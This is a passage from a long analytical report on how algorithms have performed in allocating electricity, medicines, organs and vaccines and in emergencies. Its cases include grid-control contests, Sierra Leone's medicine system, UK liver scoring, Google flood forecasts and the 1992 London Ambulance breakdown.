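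Marchesini and colleagues used standard algorithms and stopped each training run after 48 hours, so their poor results on large networks show the limits of those methods with that much computation, not the limits of AI in general. General AI models have also improved greatly since 2025, but better models would still have to be tested successfully on large grids.

Even 98% survival is a low standard for electricity. If the failed runs in Zetto's test ended halfway through the period on average, about one run in 32 failed. At that rate, a very small grid would lose supply roughly every two and a half years. The test result also comes from the best point in each training run, and an average survival rate doesn't measure how many people lost power.

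### What the simulators leave out

Rare events are hard to include because there is little data on them. Entrants in the 2020 contest could train on hundreds of years of grid data that the organisers had simulated. If the organisers' generator never produced a certain combination of ice, failed equipment and high demand, more simulated years would not have helped. The final test covered 24 weeks, so an event that happens once in twenty years would have had about a 2% chance of appearing unless the organisers added it deliberately.

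Real measurements can also be wrong. Suppose a line is at 97% of its capacity, but a faulty sensor reports 92%. Under RL2Grid's first rule, the controller does nothing because the reading is below 95%. An engineer might notice that the reading doesn't fit those from neighbouring lines, and good software can check for this too. But contest programs received the complete state of the grid, so their scores don't measure how well they detect faulty readings. Zetto's controller learned fastest when it received only the loads on the lines, without voltages or other data. That worked in a test about overloaded lines, but the controller would have no direct information about a dangerous voltage.

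Grid equipment does not always respond as commanded. A circuit breaker may stick, or a plant may respond late because its crew is dealing with a fault. A controller for a real grid has to check whether its last command took effect and have another plan if it did not. Training in a simulator where every permitted command succeeds does not teach it to do either.

Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge further gaps between RL2Grid and real grids. Real networks can have thousands of connection points, and operators can't connect every line to every busbar. Operators must also keep the grid secure against the loss of any single component (the N-1 rule), but RL2Grid only disconnects some lines at random. A controller can therefore survive a month of these tests even when one different failure would have caused a blackout.

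The same researchers tried to train the controller to treat overloads and lost supply as safety violations by penalising them. Even on the smallest grid, it controlled the network poorly and still broke the limits. Penalties only discourage unsafe actions, so bounded autonomy, where a system cannot change its limits, would need separate software or equipment to block those actions.

Some simplifications make the simulated task harder than the real one. A contest run ends when any customers lose supply, while real operators can cut off a few customers, reconnect them later and carry on. They can also phone a neighbouring grid for help. A simulator score could therefore overestimate or underestimate real performance. A trial on a live grid, in which the software recommends actions but does not carry them out, would give better evidence at little risk.

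### Tools for engineers

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses the decision-support tool GridOptions. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written with TenneT's help, reports that the tool gives engineers context and recommendations, but that engineers and software don't yet work out solutions together. Koster observed control-room staff and explored realistic cases with GridOptions in order to design a better interface. The thesis is good evidence that the tool has reached a control room, but it was not designed to measure whether GridOptions reduces overloads or costs.

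Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has built an assistant for grid operators from language-model agents, including one that schedules power plants and one that uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricane damage. According to *GridMind*, an article on the laboratory's website, the language models choose and explain the analyses, while established software does the calculations. The system advises operators and does not replace them. Researchers tested it on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Argonne reports that the results were consistently correct, but the article gives no scores. Both of these language models date from 2025, so a version using current ones might do better.

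GridMind supports a wider project to develop self-improving AI models under the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's programme to double American research productivity within a decade. The claim that AI grid models can work a thousand times faster is about connection studies, which check whether a new plant or large customer can join the network safely. Faster studies could shorten long queues for connections, but they would not make a live grid run a thousand times better.

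RTE's newer work also concerns grid studies. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026), both of RTE, connected language-model agents to the company's simulation software. When an engineer asks what would happen if a line were lost, a planning agent proposes the steps, the engineer approves the plan, and other agents run the simulations. The system can also save the work as a program for someone else to check and repeat. In early tests, including some on RTE networks of realistic size, an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis, but Picault and Goubet had not yet measured how often it succeeds.

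*An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) reports a test of a system sold by Grid Agents on 519 engineering tasks. The test checked each answer and whether the agent had run the right study on the right version of the network. The company's system scored 99.9%. Codex CLI, a general coding agent that could write and run its own programs, scored 99.4%, while the best language model without tools scored only 41%. Grid Agents ran the test itself, and its product scored only half a percentage point higher than the coding agent. The much larger gap between models with and without tools supports Argonne's decision to leave the calculations to established software.

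The same study shows that an AI agent can still benefit from conventional optimisation. In five cases, the agent had to choose network upgrades so that a new project could connect. It solved every overload by itself, but its plans cost far more than necessary. When it could call an optimiser, the average cost fell by 33% to 67%. In one case with 118 connection points, the cost fell from 395 million dollars to 166 million, but an engineer who checked only for safety would have approved the more expensive plan.

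Independent researchers report similar progress with operational questions. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) describe an assistant that completed 93.7% of its test tasks on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network.

All of these tools leave the final decision to people. In its 2020 paper, RTE's team preferred an assistant to a fully autonomous grid because somebody has to coordinate with other operators, explain decisions and take responsibility for them. The team thought that only people could reasonably do this at the time. Better performance in a simulator would not by itself show that an AI could do it.

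### Automatic AI dispatch in China

Because of the size of its network, China's State Grid would be the most important example of AI control on a live grid if it already let AI dispatch power plants automatically. Its engineers can clearly build strong controllers, as shown by their team's third place on both tracks of the 2020 contest, which outside organisers scored on hidden test data. But the contest used a simulated network, so the result is not evidence about live dispatch. To support a claim of automatic AI dispatch, the company would need to publish the region and period, the share of orders sent without human approval, and a comparison with its previous software. It would also need to distinguish the new AI from automatic generation control, which has sent orders to power plants without human approval for decades.

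## What have algorithms achieved in distributing medicines, vaccines and organs?

The strongest evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where a machine-learning system raised patients' use of free medicines by an estimated 19% in its first five districts. Results elsewhere are weaker or harder to interpret. The predicted benefits of Britain's formula for ranking liver patients come from a simulation, and American organ procurement organisations increasingly skip patients on their ranked lists. In England, independent analysts found no measurable gain from a hospital tool that the health service had credited with large improvements.

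Errors in medical supply take much longer to detect than errors on a power grid. A medicines agency may not learn for months that a clinic ran out of a medicine, and it may never learn how many patients left without treatment.

### Why the most accurate forecast may not give the best allocation

A medicines agency has to divide a limited stock among many clinics before it knows how many patients will come. If it sends a clinic too little, patients go without. If it sends too much, the surplus may expire on the shelf while another clinic runs out. For a single medicine, the agency's task is to:

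- minimise the expected total, over all clinics, of max(demand − delivery − stock on the shelf, 0);
- keep the sum of all deliveries within the central stock.

The "max" sets a clinic's shortage to zero when the clinic has more than enough, so a surplus at one clinic can't cancel out a shortage at another.

Suppose the agency has 100 boxes for two clinics that will each need 100 this quarter. Clinic A already has 100 on the shelf and clinic B has none, so all the boxes should go to B. But the agency has only forecasts of what each clinic will need. If the forecasts add up to more than 100, it cuts each clinic's delivery by the same number of boxes, which is the best rule when all the forecasts are equally uncertain.

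| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average error | Sent to A | Sent to B | Shortage at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Forecast 2 | 120 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Forecast 2 is more accurate, but it makes A look 20 boxes short. A then gets ten boxes it doesn't need, and B gets ten too few. The much larger error in forecast 1 is harmless because A should get nothing anyway. Ordinary training methods penalise errors by their size, whether or not they change any deliveries.

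### Essential medicines in Sierra Leone

Since 2010 Sierra Leone has offered free medicines to pregnant women and children under five. International donors provide most of the stock, and the National Medical Supplies Agency distributes it every quarter. Until 2023 the agency relied mainly on a spreadsheet that predicted each clinic's demand from its average over the previous three months, so its forecasts were slow to reflect the malaria season or an outbreak. District pharmacists often made large changes to the forecasts because they thought the numbers didn't match real needs.

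According to agency officials, about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled. Better distribution could have met some of these requests. In one district in early 2022, 22% of the facilities with stock had more than they needed, while others remained short.

Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, describe the system that replaced the spreadsheet. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built it with the agency. Each quarter it works as follows:

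1. It collects monthly records of what each clinic gave to patients. A clinic with empty shelves gives out nothing however many people ask, so the system ignores the months when a clinic ran out.
2. It trains one model on the records of all the clinics together, because each clinic had at most 37 monthly records for any one product. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
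3. Where records are poor, which is more common in poorer areas, it moves the forecast towards an estimate of the local population from census and satellite data.
4. It makes a trial allocation, finds the clinics that would probably run short, gives their records more weight and trains the model again. This step is called decision-aware learning, and it addresses the problem in the two-clinic example.
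5. An optimiser divides the stock to minimise the expected shortage. Boxes close to expiry go to larger facilities, which are more likely to use them in time.

The optimiser handles each product separately, so nobody has to decide how many courses of antibiotics are worth one dose of a drug that prevents bleeding after childbirth.

Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022) had already tried decision-aware learning on past data for eight medicines in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*. In the later study's test on past data, the complete system left 98% less demand unmet than the spreadsheet. The decision-aware step contributed little to this, as adding it cut unmet demand by only 5%. Better forecasts mattered far more, since an optimiser that used three-month averages left about eight times as much demand unmet as the full system.

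The field test began in the second quarter of 2023. Five of the country's 16 districts were randomly selected to start first, and the other eleven kept the old process for one more quarter. The researchers compared the two groups using a refinement of the method in Cicala's study of electricity markets. They weighted the clinics in the eleven districts so that their earlier use of medicines followed the same trend as in the five. Patients in the five districts received 19% more of the allocated products than this comparison predicted. Other methods of analysis in the study, which was published in *Nature*, gave increases of 15% to 27%.

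Clinics don't record the people they turn away, so the researchers counted the medicines patients received. If demand stays the same, an increase in medicines received means an equal fall in unmet demand, as long as clinics don't give medicines to people who don't need them. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none.

The exact figure is uncertain, and the published standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 34%. Even that range may be too narrow, because the schedule randomised whole districts rather than the 1,058 individual facilities in the analysis, and a local event in one or two of the five districts could have changed the result. Several authors also work for the agency or the health ministry. However, the researchers also compared the system's products nationwide with 25 others that the agency was still allocating in the old way, and found a reassuring increase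 of 18%.

The gain was also much smaller than the test on past data had suggested. If 42% of demand had really gone unmet, removing 98% of that shortfall would have raised patients' use by about 70%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because clinics may have requested more than they needed and the earlier test assumed unusually low stocks. Still, the gap is a good reason to be careful with results from simulations alone.

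Larger facilities, which the agency wanted to prioritise, gained 36%. Small clinics showed no clear improvement. Facilities that had stockouts before the trial gained 32%, but the overall number of stockouts did not fall significantly.

Agency planners and district pharmacists reviewed every allocation and could override it, but they rarely changed much. Deliveries matched the recommendations exactly in Tonkolili district and differed most in Pujehun, by an average of about 11% on the researchers' scale. Some changes corrected for out-of-date records or kept a larger reserve of a particular item, but the researchers attribute most of the gap in Pujehun and one other district to problems with logistics and communication. They estimate that the gain was 37% where staff followed the recommendations. There were too few departures for the study to show whether any particular override was a mistake.

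The government extended the system to all public health facilities in the third quarter of 2023 and now owns it. Its servers cost 30 dollars a month. In the following quarter, the agency allocated nothing because donors had sent too little.

### Livers in the United Kingdom

Allocating livers depends on a similar calculation, but each liver goes to one person, and those who wait may die. British transplant centres used to allocate livers among their own patients. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation of three alternatives, which ranked patients by need (how soon they would die without a transplant), utility (how long they would live with one) or benefit (how much longer they would live with one than without). In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life in total.

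Since March 2018, a national list has ranked patients by benefit whenever a liver becomes available from a donor who has suffered brain death. The formula is the Transplant Benefit Score:

benefit = expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one

The score counts survival over the next five years only. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live for 4.8 of those years with a transplant and 3.5 without, a benefit of 1.3 years. A 60-year-old can expect 4.3 years with a transplant and 1.5 without, a benefit of 2.8 years, so the 60-year-old gets priority. This may be the right decision if the younger patient can safely wait. But a transplant might also give the younger patient another 30 years after the fifth, and the older patient another ten, and the score excludes those later years.

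Critics argue that the five-year limit therefore puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Without the limit, however, the ranking would rely on forecasts of survival over periods such as 30 years, which are much less reliable, and it would favour young people almost automatically. Statistics can't determine how much a year of life in the distant future should count.

Another criticism is that the score ranks people with liver cancer too low. Their livers often still work fairly well, so a model may predict that they can wait, even though the tumour could grow until a transplant is no longer possible. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which used American data, found that transplants extended the lives of people with the most common liver cancer, but that patients without cancer were likely to gain more because their livers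 were in worse condition. This gives some support to ranking cancer patients lower on average, but it doesn't show that the British formula predicts correctly for a patient whose tumour is growing quickly.

Surgeons can refuse a liver they think is unsuitable, but the liver then normally goes to the next patient on the national list. They have much less freedom than before 2018 to choose which of their own patients receives a liver.

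### Organs offered outside the ranked list in the United States

American rules also require a ranked list, but staff often depart from it. When an organ becomes available, a computer ranks compatible patients by medical urgency, distance and other factors, and regional organ procurement organisations must offer the organ in that order. *Allocation out of sequence (AOOS)*, a page from the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), defines an out-of-sequence allocation as one that deviates from the list and is inconsistent with the network's policy.

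In 2024, procurement organisations skipped patients in 19% of transplants from deceased donors, about six times the rate of a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

The usual defence of skipping patients is that it saves organs from waste. A kidney deteriorates outside the body, and if twenty hospitals each take half an hour to refuse it, ten hours pass before the next patient gets an offer. Staff may prefer to phone a hospital that often accepts difficult kidneys. When they skip patients, they record a code for the reason, and one code covers attempts to place an organ quickly.

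The people passed over may unknowingly lose a transplant that the rules entitled them to. Becker's Hospital Review, citing *The New York Times*, attributes part of the increase to favouritism and convenience. Procurement organisations also have an incentive to place organs fast, because the government assesses them mainly on their donation and transplantation rates, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Organ Procurement and Transplantation*.

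The defence could be true of some organs and the complaint of others. The count of skipped patients can't show how many organs offered out of sequence would have gone to waste if staff had followed the list. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar organs offered in and out of sequence.

In February 2025, without waiting for such a study, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, ordered it to plan corrections to its policies. The government's lawyers had concluded that a clause on wasted organs does not allow procurement organisations to make out-of-sequence offers. HRSA explained that the clause applies to transplant hospitals that have already received an organ the intended patient can't use. OPTN (2025) responded the next month with a plan for new policies and stricter compliance, and in August the health department launched a public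 dashboard of skipped patients.

In the latest federal action, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services finalised a wider rule on procurement organisations on 3 November 2026. The rule keeps performance ratings and should open 35 service areas to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). An organisation that fears losing its area still has a strong reason to place every organ it can, but HRSA now insists that it follow the list. Without a lawful fast route for organs that many hospitals refuse, the stricter policy could make allocation fairer but waste more organs.

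### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford Medicine, a hospital group in California, used a much simpler formula in December 2020 to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The resulting list included only seven of about 1,300 resident doctors. Residents are qualified doctors in training, and many of them were treating Covid patients every day.

Stanford's vaccine distribution formula used age, details of each person's job and public health guidance, according to STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020). It was a set of rules without machine learning. Karen Hao, a journalist who investigated it, told Marketplace that it was not very complex and that researchers had argued about whether it counted as an algorithm.

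Residents heard that their youth and lack of an assigned location had counted against them in the calculation, according to a ProPublica article republished by Route Fifty (2020). Age is a sensible measure of a person's risk of dying from Covid, but it does not measure how often that person meets infected patients. Without a location, the calculation lacked information that could have compensated for this. In their letter of protest, they complained that the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

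Stanford's leaders could have found the fault without technical knowledge by counting how many people in each job were on the list. In a letter published in part by Michigan Public (2020), the chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, the error had come to light on a Tuesday and leaders had decided not to revise the list before its release later that week.

According to a resident quoted in The Stanford Daily, residents, senior doctors, the heads of training programmes and department chairs had no part in the process. These were the people most likely to object. After a protest on the Friday, Stanford's hospital leaders apologised, then dropped the formula and gave more doses to residents. They had the authority to override the list throughout, but used it only after the protest.

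### The NHS Federated Data Platform

England's NHS Federated Data Platform, a much bigger project, connects data across the health service and gives hospital staff tools for managing waiting lists, scheduling operations and planning when patients can go home. Palantir, an American software company, won a £330 million contract in 2023 to supply it. NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, operate their own local versions and still make the decisions, so the platform is not strictly a single AI system.

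NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports that 139 trusts were live on the platform by the end of May 2026 and 137 were reporting benefits. But a government official said that 52 of the 139 did not use any of the platform's apps, according to The Week, which cited the *London Review of Books*.

The best-studied tool is OPTICA, which helps staff arrange care for patients who are well enough to leave hospital. NHS England reported that delays fell by 13.58% among patients who had stayed more than a week at trusts that adopted it. In a case study published by NHS England, the South Tyneside and Sunderland trust reported a 37% fall among patients who had stayed more than three weeks.

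The Health Foundation (2026), an independent charity, compared trusts with and without OPTICA and found no meaningful difference in delays. Performance at the trusts with OPTICA had been improving slowly before they adopted it, and continued to improve at about the same rate. A before-and-after comparison would therefore be misleading, because the improvement would probably have happened without the tool. The charity also found that performance had become markedly worse at South Tyneside and Sunderland.

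The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), which oversees official statistics, investigated NHS England's claims, and NHS England agreed to state prominently that its before-and-after figures can't show cause and effect. In a later letter to the Health Foundation, the regulator pointed out that the two analyses covered different patients. The charity included short stays, while NHS England counted only stays of more than seven days, the stays the tool is meant for. A benefit for long-stay patients could therefore be hard to see in the charity's figures, but nobody has yet demonstrated one with a proper comparison group.

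The result for operating theatres is more favourable. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that one trust, Chelsea and Westminster, used its theatres 5.7% more in 2022 than it would have without the platform, according to NHS England's *Measuring the impact*. This at least compares the outcome with an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, but the result from one trust can't represent all 139 trusts.

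An Imperial team began a wider £700,000 evaluation in 2026, and Digital Health (2026) reports that its findings are due in 2029. The government has already decided to end Palantir's contract in March 2029 and to start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027, according to The New Arab. It will therefore have to write the requirements for the next platform before it has the full evidence on the current one. Officials project a lifetime cost of £1.1 billion and benefits of £808 million, TechRadar reported, so even a modest error in the estimated benefits matters.

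### Measuring gains and judging overrides

Sierra Leone could measure its gain because clinics already recorded what patients received and the government phased the system in on a randomised schedule. The other eleven districts had to wait only one quarter. English trusts also keep detailed records, but they joined the platform at different times and NHS England had no comparison group in place. Britain's liver scheme changed the ranking for the whole country at once, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement in survival since 2018 came from the formula and how much from better surgery and drugs.

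Overrides are most useful when staff have information that the system lacks. A pharmacist in Sierra Leone who sees that a stock record is out of date can correct an error the optimiser cannot detect. American procurement staff may also know which hospitals will accept a hard-to-place kidney, so letting them skip patients on the list can save an organ. It can also allow favouritism, because their organisation benefits from a quick placement and the skipped patients have no say.

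As with NESO's skip rate for batteries, the number of departures doesn't show which of these is more common. American regulators at least have a code for each skipped patient. In Sierra Leone, the researchers had to compare the pharmacists' documents and invoices by hand to find out what staff had changed. To judge an override, an agency would also need to record what the person who made it knew at the time and what happened to the patients who lost out as a result.

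## What have algorithms achieved in emergencies?

Algorithms have worked best in emergencies where the signal is clear and a false alarm does little harm, such as stopping trains when an earthquake begins. Machine learning has brought better flood forecasts to many countries, but these forecasts still miss most severe floods. In Copenhagen, software detected more cardiac arrests than the staff who answered the calls, yet showing staff the alerts did not measurably change how many they recognised. The best-known failure came in London in 1992, when a computer sent ambulances using wrong information about their locations.

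These examples cover four tasks: warning people, answering calls, sending crews and distributing aid. An algorithm that does one of them well may be no help with the others.

### Earthquake alarms and trains

An earthquake sends out weak waves at roughly 6 km per second and destructive ones at about 3.5 km per second. A sensor 20 km from the source detects the first waves after about three seconds. If the software takes three more seconds to raise the alarm, a railway 100 km from the source has about 22 seconds before the destructive waves arrive.

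When an earthquake strikes, Japan's high-speed railways automatically cut power to the line, which makes the trains brake. A controller could not assess the reading and telephone every driver in time. A train at 300 km/h needs more than a minute to stop, so a short warning only gives it time to slow down, and close to the source there may be no useful warning. A passenger train derailed near the epicentre of an earthquake in 2004, and another derailed in 2022. In the much larger earthquake of March 2011, the only train to derail on the high-speed lines was an empty test train.

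Engineers can make the earthquake alarm very sensitive because a needless stop delays passengers, while a missed earthquake could kill hundreds. People control the alarm by choosing its settings beforehand, as they do with protective relays on the grid. It compares ground movement with those settings, so its record is little help in judging AI that has to interpret a confused situation.

### Flood forecasts from machine learning

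Google began issuing flood warnings in 2018. By the 2021 monsoon they covered parts of India and Bangladesh where more than 350 million people live, according to *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021). The system was designed for large, gauged rivers, but only a few per cent of the world's river basins are gauged, and poor countries tend to have the least data.

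In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested a model for rivers without gauges. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It predicts each river's daily flow from a year of past weather, a seven-day weather forecast and fixed facts about the basin, such as its soil. The researchers, most of them at Google, used records from 5,680 gauges and tested the model only at gauges and in years left out of its training.

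They compared it with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system, which simulates the physics of rivers. The comparison used precision (the share of predicted floods that happened) and recall (the share of actual floods that the model predicted), combined into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Google's flood forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day. This is a large improvement, but GloFAS was a weak baseline in many places. For floods of a size that occurs once in five years on average, Google's model had a mean F1 score of only 0.21 out of 1 in South America.

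Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, reran Nearing and colleagues' evaluation with stricter criteria. Suppose a river's flow exceeds 1,000 cubic metres per second once in ten years, but the model's simulated flow exceeds 700 once in ten years. Nearing and colleagues counted a success if the model passed 700 within two days of the river passing 1,000. Li and colleagues required the model to pass 1,000 on the same day as the river.

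| Average interval between floods of this size | Missed floods, original criteria | False warnings, original criteria | Missed floods, strict criteria | False warnings, strict criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

These figures are all for same-day estimates, and forecasts further ahead would be less accurate. The strict criteria are harsh in one respect, because they count a flood that arrives just after midnight instead of just before as both a miss and a false warning. Using the model's own scale is also a reasonable way to correct a model that always predicts too little water. But an engineer needs the real flow to know whether a river will overflow a flood wall, and a two-day error is large for an estimate of today's conditions. Even on the original criteria, the model missed two-thirds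 of ten-year floods, though it outperformed GloFAS on both sets of criteria.

Whether such forecasts are good enough depends on what people do with them. Acting on a warning pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *L* the loss that acting would prevent and *C* the cost of acting. If moving a village's grain costs 1,000 dollars and would save 10,000, it pays when *p* is above 10%. At the original criteria's precision of 32% for ten-year floods, the village should move the grain. At the strict criteria's 7%, it should not.

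Local evaluations can be more informative than a global average. The Mali Red Cross starts its flood preparations when water levels upstream pass a trigger, which gives at most four days' notice. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* found that both systems were skilful enough to support earlier action in flood-prone regions of Mali. Li and colleagues also note that models calibrated to one region often outperform global ones, so Google's forecasts are most useful where no good local service exists.

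Google has since replaced the model. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model's six-day forecasts were as accurate as the old model's same-day forecasts in basins whose gauge records it had trained on. In other basins, the gain was only one day. The paper's main measure covers river flow throughout the year, so it doesn't resolve the criticism about severe floods. The new model also uses AI weather forecasts, which improved the timing of its predictions but smoothed out some of the variation in flow.

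In 2026 Google added warnings of urban floods up to 24 hours ahead. According to heise online's *Groundsource*, it built the data for them by extracting records of 2.6 million past floods from news reports, and in manual checks 82% of the extracted events were accurate enough for practical analysis. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a language-model system that compares a developing flood with similar past ones and chooses settings for a conventional river model. Human forecasters review the result before releasing any warning.

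### Cardiac arrests on emergency calls

In Copenhagen, software analyses emergency calls and estimates every second how likely it is that someone is in cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial, run from September 2018 to December 2019, of software that alerts dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. When the software suspected an arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an alert or not. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the analysis, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

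The software itself detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% recognised by dispatchers. If the dispatchers who saw its alerts had acted on every one, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner.

The trial's design partly explains the gap. It included only cardiac arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those. Following every alert could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a difference of ten. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, so it doesn't show that the alerts were useless.

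Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. More than four out of five were false, and the software gave no explanation for them, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes. People who work with machines often have the opposite problem of trusting them too much, known as automation bias. Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have trained the dispatchers more, but also called for fewer false alerts.

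If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would increase urgent responses by only 2.7%, which may be worthwhile for a service with ambulances to spare. The software also failed to process a quarter of all calls during the trial because its servers lacked capacity.

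This software predates today's language models. Call centres have begun using language models to transcribe and translate calls and to handle non-emergency lines, but there seems to be no published randomised trial of one on live emergency calls.

### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

Until October 1992, staff at the London Ambulance Service wrote each call on paper and chose an ambulance themselves. A new computer system was meant to take over much of this work, using radio messages that reported each vehicle's position and availability. Managers introduced it although the software was incomplete and had known faults, as The Independent reported in *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

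The official inquiry, published as South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), traced how the service broke down:

1. On 26 October, the service put the system into full use across London. It also rearranged the control room and removed the paper records that staff had used to notice and correct mistakes.
2. Radio messages went missing and crews sometimes pressed the wrong buttons, so the computer's record of where ambulances were became less accurate.
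3. The computer then made poor choices from this record. Some patients got two ambulances, while others waited hours.
4. Each discrepancy produced a message for staff to deal with. The messages arrived faster than staff could clear them, and urgent ones disappeared from the screen.
5. Callers who were still waiting rang again, which added more work. Frustrated crews made more errors in reporting their status, and the record became worse still.

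The next day, staff went back to choosing ambulances themselves, while still using the computer to take calls. The computer did not crash until 4 November, after a small programming error had gradually used up the server's memory. The backup had not been adequately tested and failed to take over, so staff returned to pen and paper.

The number of deaths is uncertain. *Safety failure*, a Cambridge account of the case, says about 20 people are believed to have died as a result. The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, but that doesn't establish that late ambulances caused those deaths.

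The ambulance computer had no independent measurement to show that its map was wrong, whereas in a power grid the frequency quickly reveals a wrong demand figure. The control-room staff could have noticed the error, but they had lost their paper records and were overwhelmed by messages.

### New York's fire companies

In the 1970s, New York officials used mathematical models to help decide which fire companies to keep. The Fire Department had been working with a city branch of RAND, a research organisation, since 1968. In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies, moved seven others and began to send fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the modellers' own account.

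The models predicted how long fire engines would take to arrive. On a short trip, an engine accelerates for half the distance and brakes for the rest. On a longer one, it also cruises in between. If *D* is the distance, *a* the acceleration and *v* the cruising speed, the travel time is:

- 2√(*D*/*a*) for a short trip;
- *v*/*a* + *D*/*v* for a longer one.

Under the formula, doubling a short distance adds only 41% to a fire engine's predicted travel time. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) checked the formula in a field experiment and concluded that traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on average speed.

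They needed an average distance to compare whole districts. In the simplest version of such a model, this distance is proportional to the square root of the area per available company. Closing one of ten companies then raises the average distance by 5%, but closing one of five in a district of the same size raises it by 12%. The formula therefore favours closures where companies are close together, even though a district may have many companies because it has many fires. UFOA, the fire officers' union, says this approach picked out areas with "favorable response times" for closures.

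RAND's researchers did allow for some of this. They compared areas with similar levels of hazard, and RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) included the number of alarms and the time that companies spent on each. Like the pharmacists in Sierra Leone, senior fire chiefs had information that the models lacked. The chiefs reviewed the list of proposed closures and, according to an account by the writer Joe Flood quoted in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, removed from it companies near sites such as a large hospital or gas tanks.

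A deeper weakness is that travel time is only a proxy for deaths and damage. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) reported initial findings, based on 115,000 fires, on how an engine's travel distance affected damage. It was published five years after the first closures.

The public health researchers Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blame the cuts for much of the destruction in the South Bronx. The introduction to their *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017) calls the basis of RAND's claims "flimsy pseudoscience". That is too harsh a description of a travel-time formula that researchers had tested with real fire engines. Closing companies plausibly made matters worse where fires were already increasing. But demand on the department had been rising steeply before 1972, landlords were abandoning buildings, and the city was short of money. Without similar districts that kept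 their companies for comparison, nobody can say how many fires the models caused or how many closures the city would have made without them.

### Emergency cash in Togo

Togo's government had to distribute aid quickly when Covid-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working in April 2020. It had no register of household incomes, and its last census was from 2011. Its first payments therefore went to informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter register. It wanted to expand the aid to the countryside and reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons (small districts), but could afford to pay only 29% of the people there.

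*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) describes the system, which Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to design and evaluate. The researchers first used satellite images to identify the poorest cantons. They then surveyed thousands of phone users about their living standards and trained a model to predict poverty from records of phone use. The government paid the subscribers with the lowest predicted wealth.

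The table shows exclusion errors, the share of the poorest 29% whom each method would have missed. The national figures come from a simulation.

| Method | Rural programme | National programme (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
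| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Ten-question poverty survey of every household | No data | 40% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural programme, though it missed more than half of the poorest people. In the national simulation, paying farm workers was slightly better. A poverty survey of every household would have been better still, but Togo could not have carried one out during the pandemic. Even a mediocre algorithm was an improvement on the original rule, which did worse than choosing people at random because most of the poorest people were farmers.

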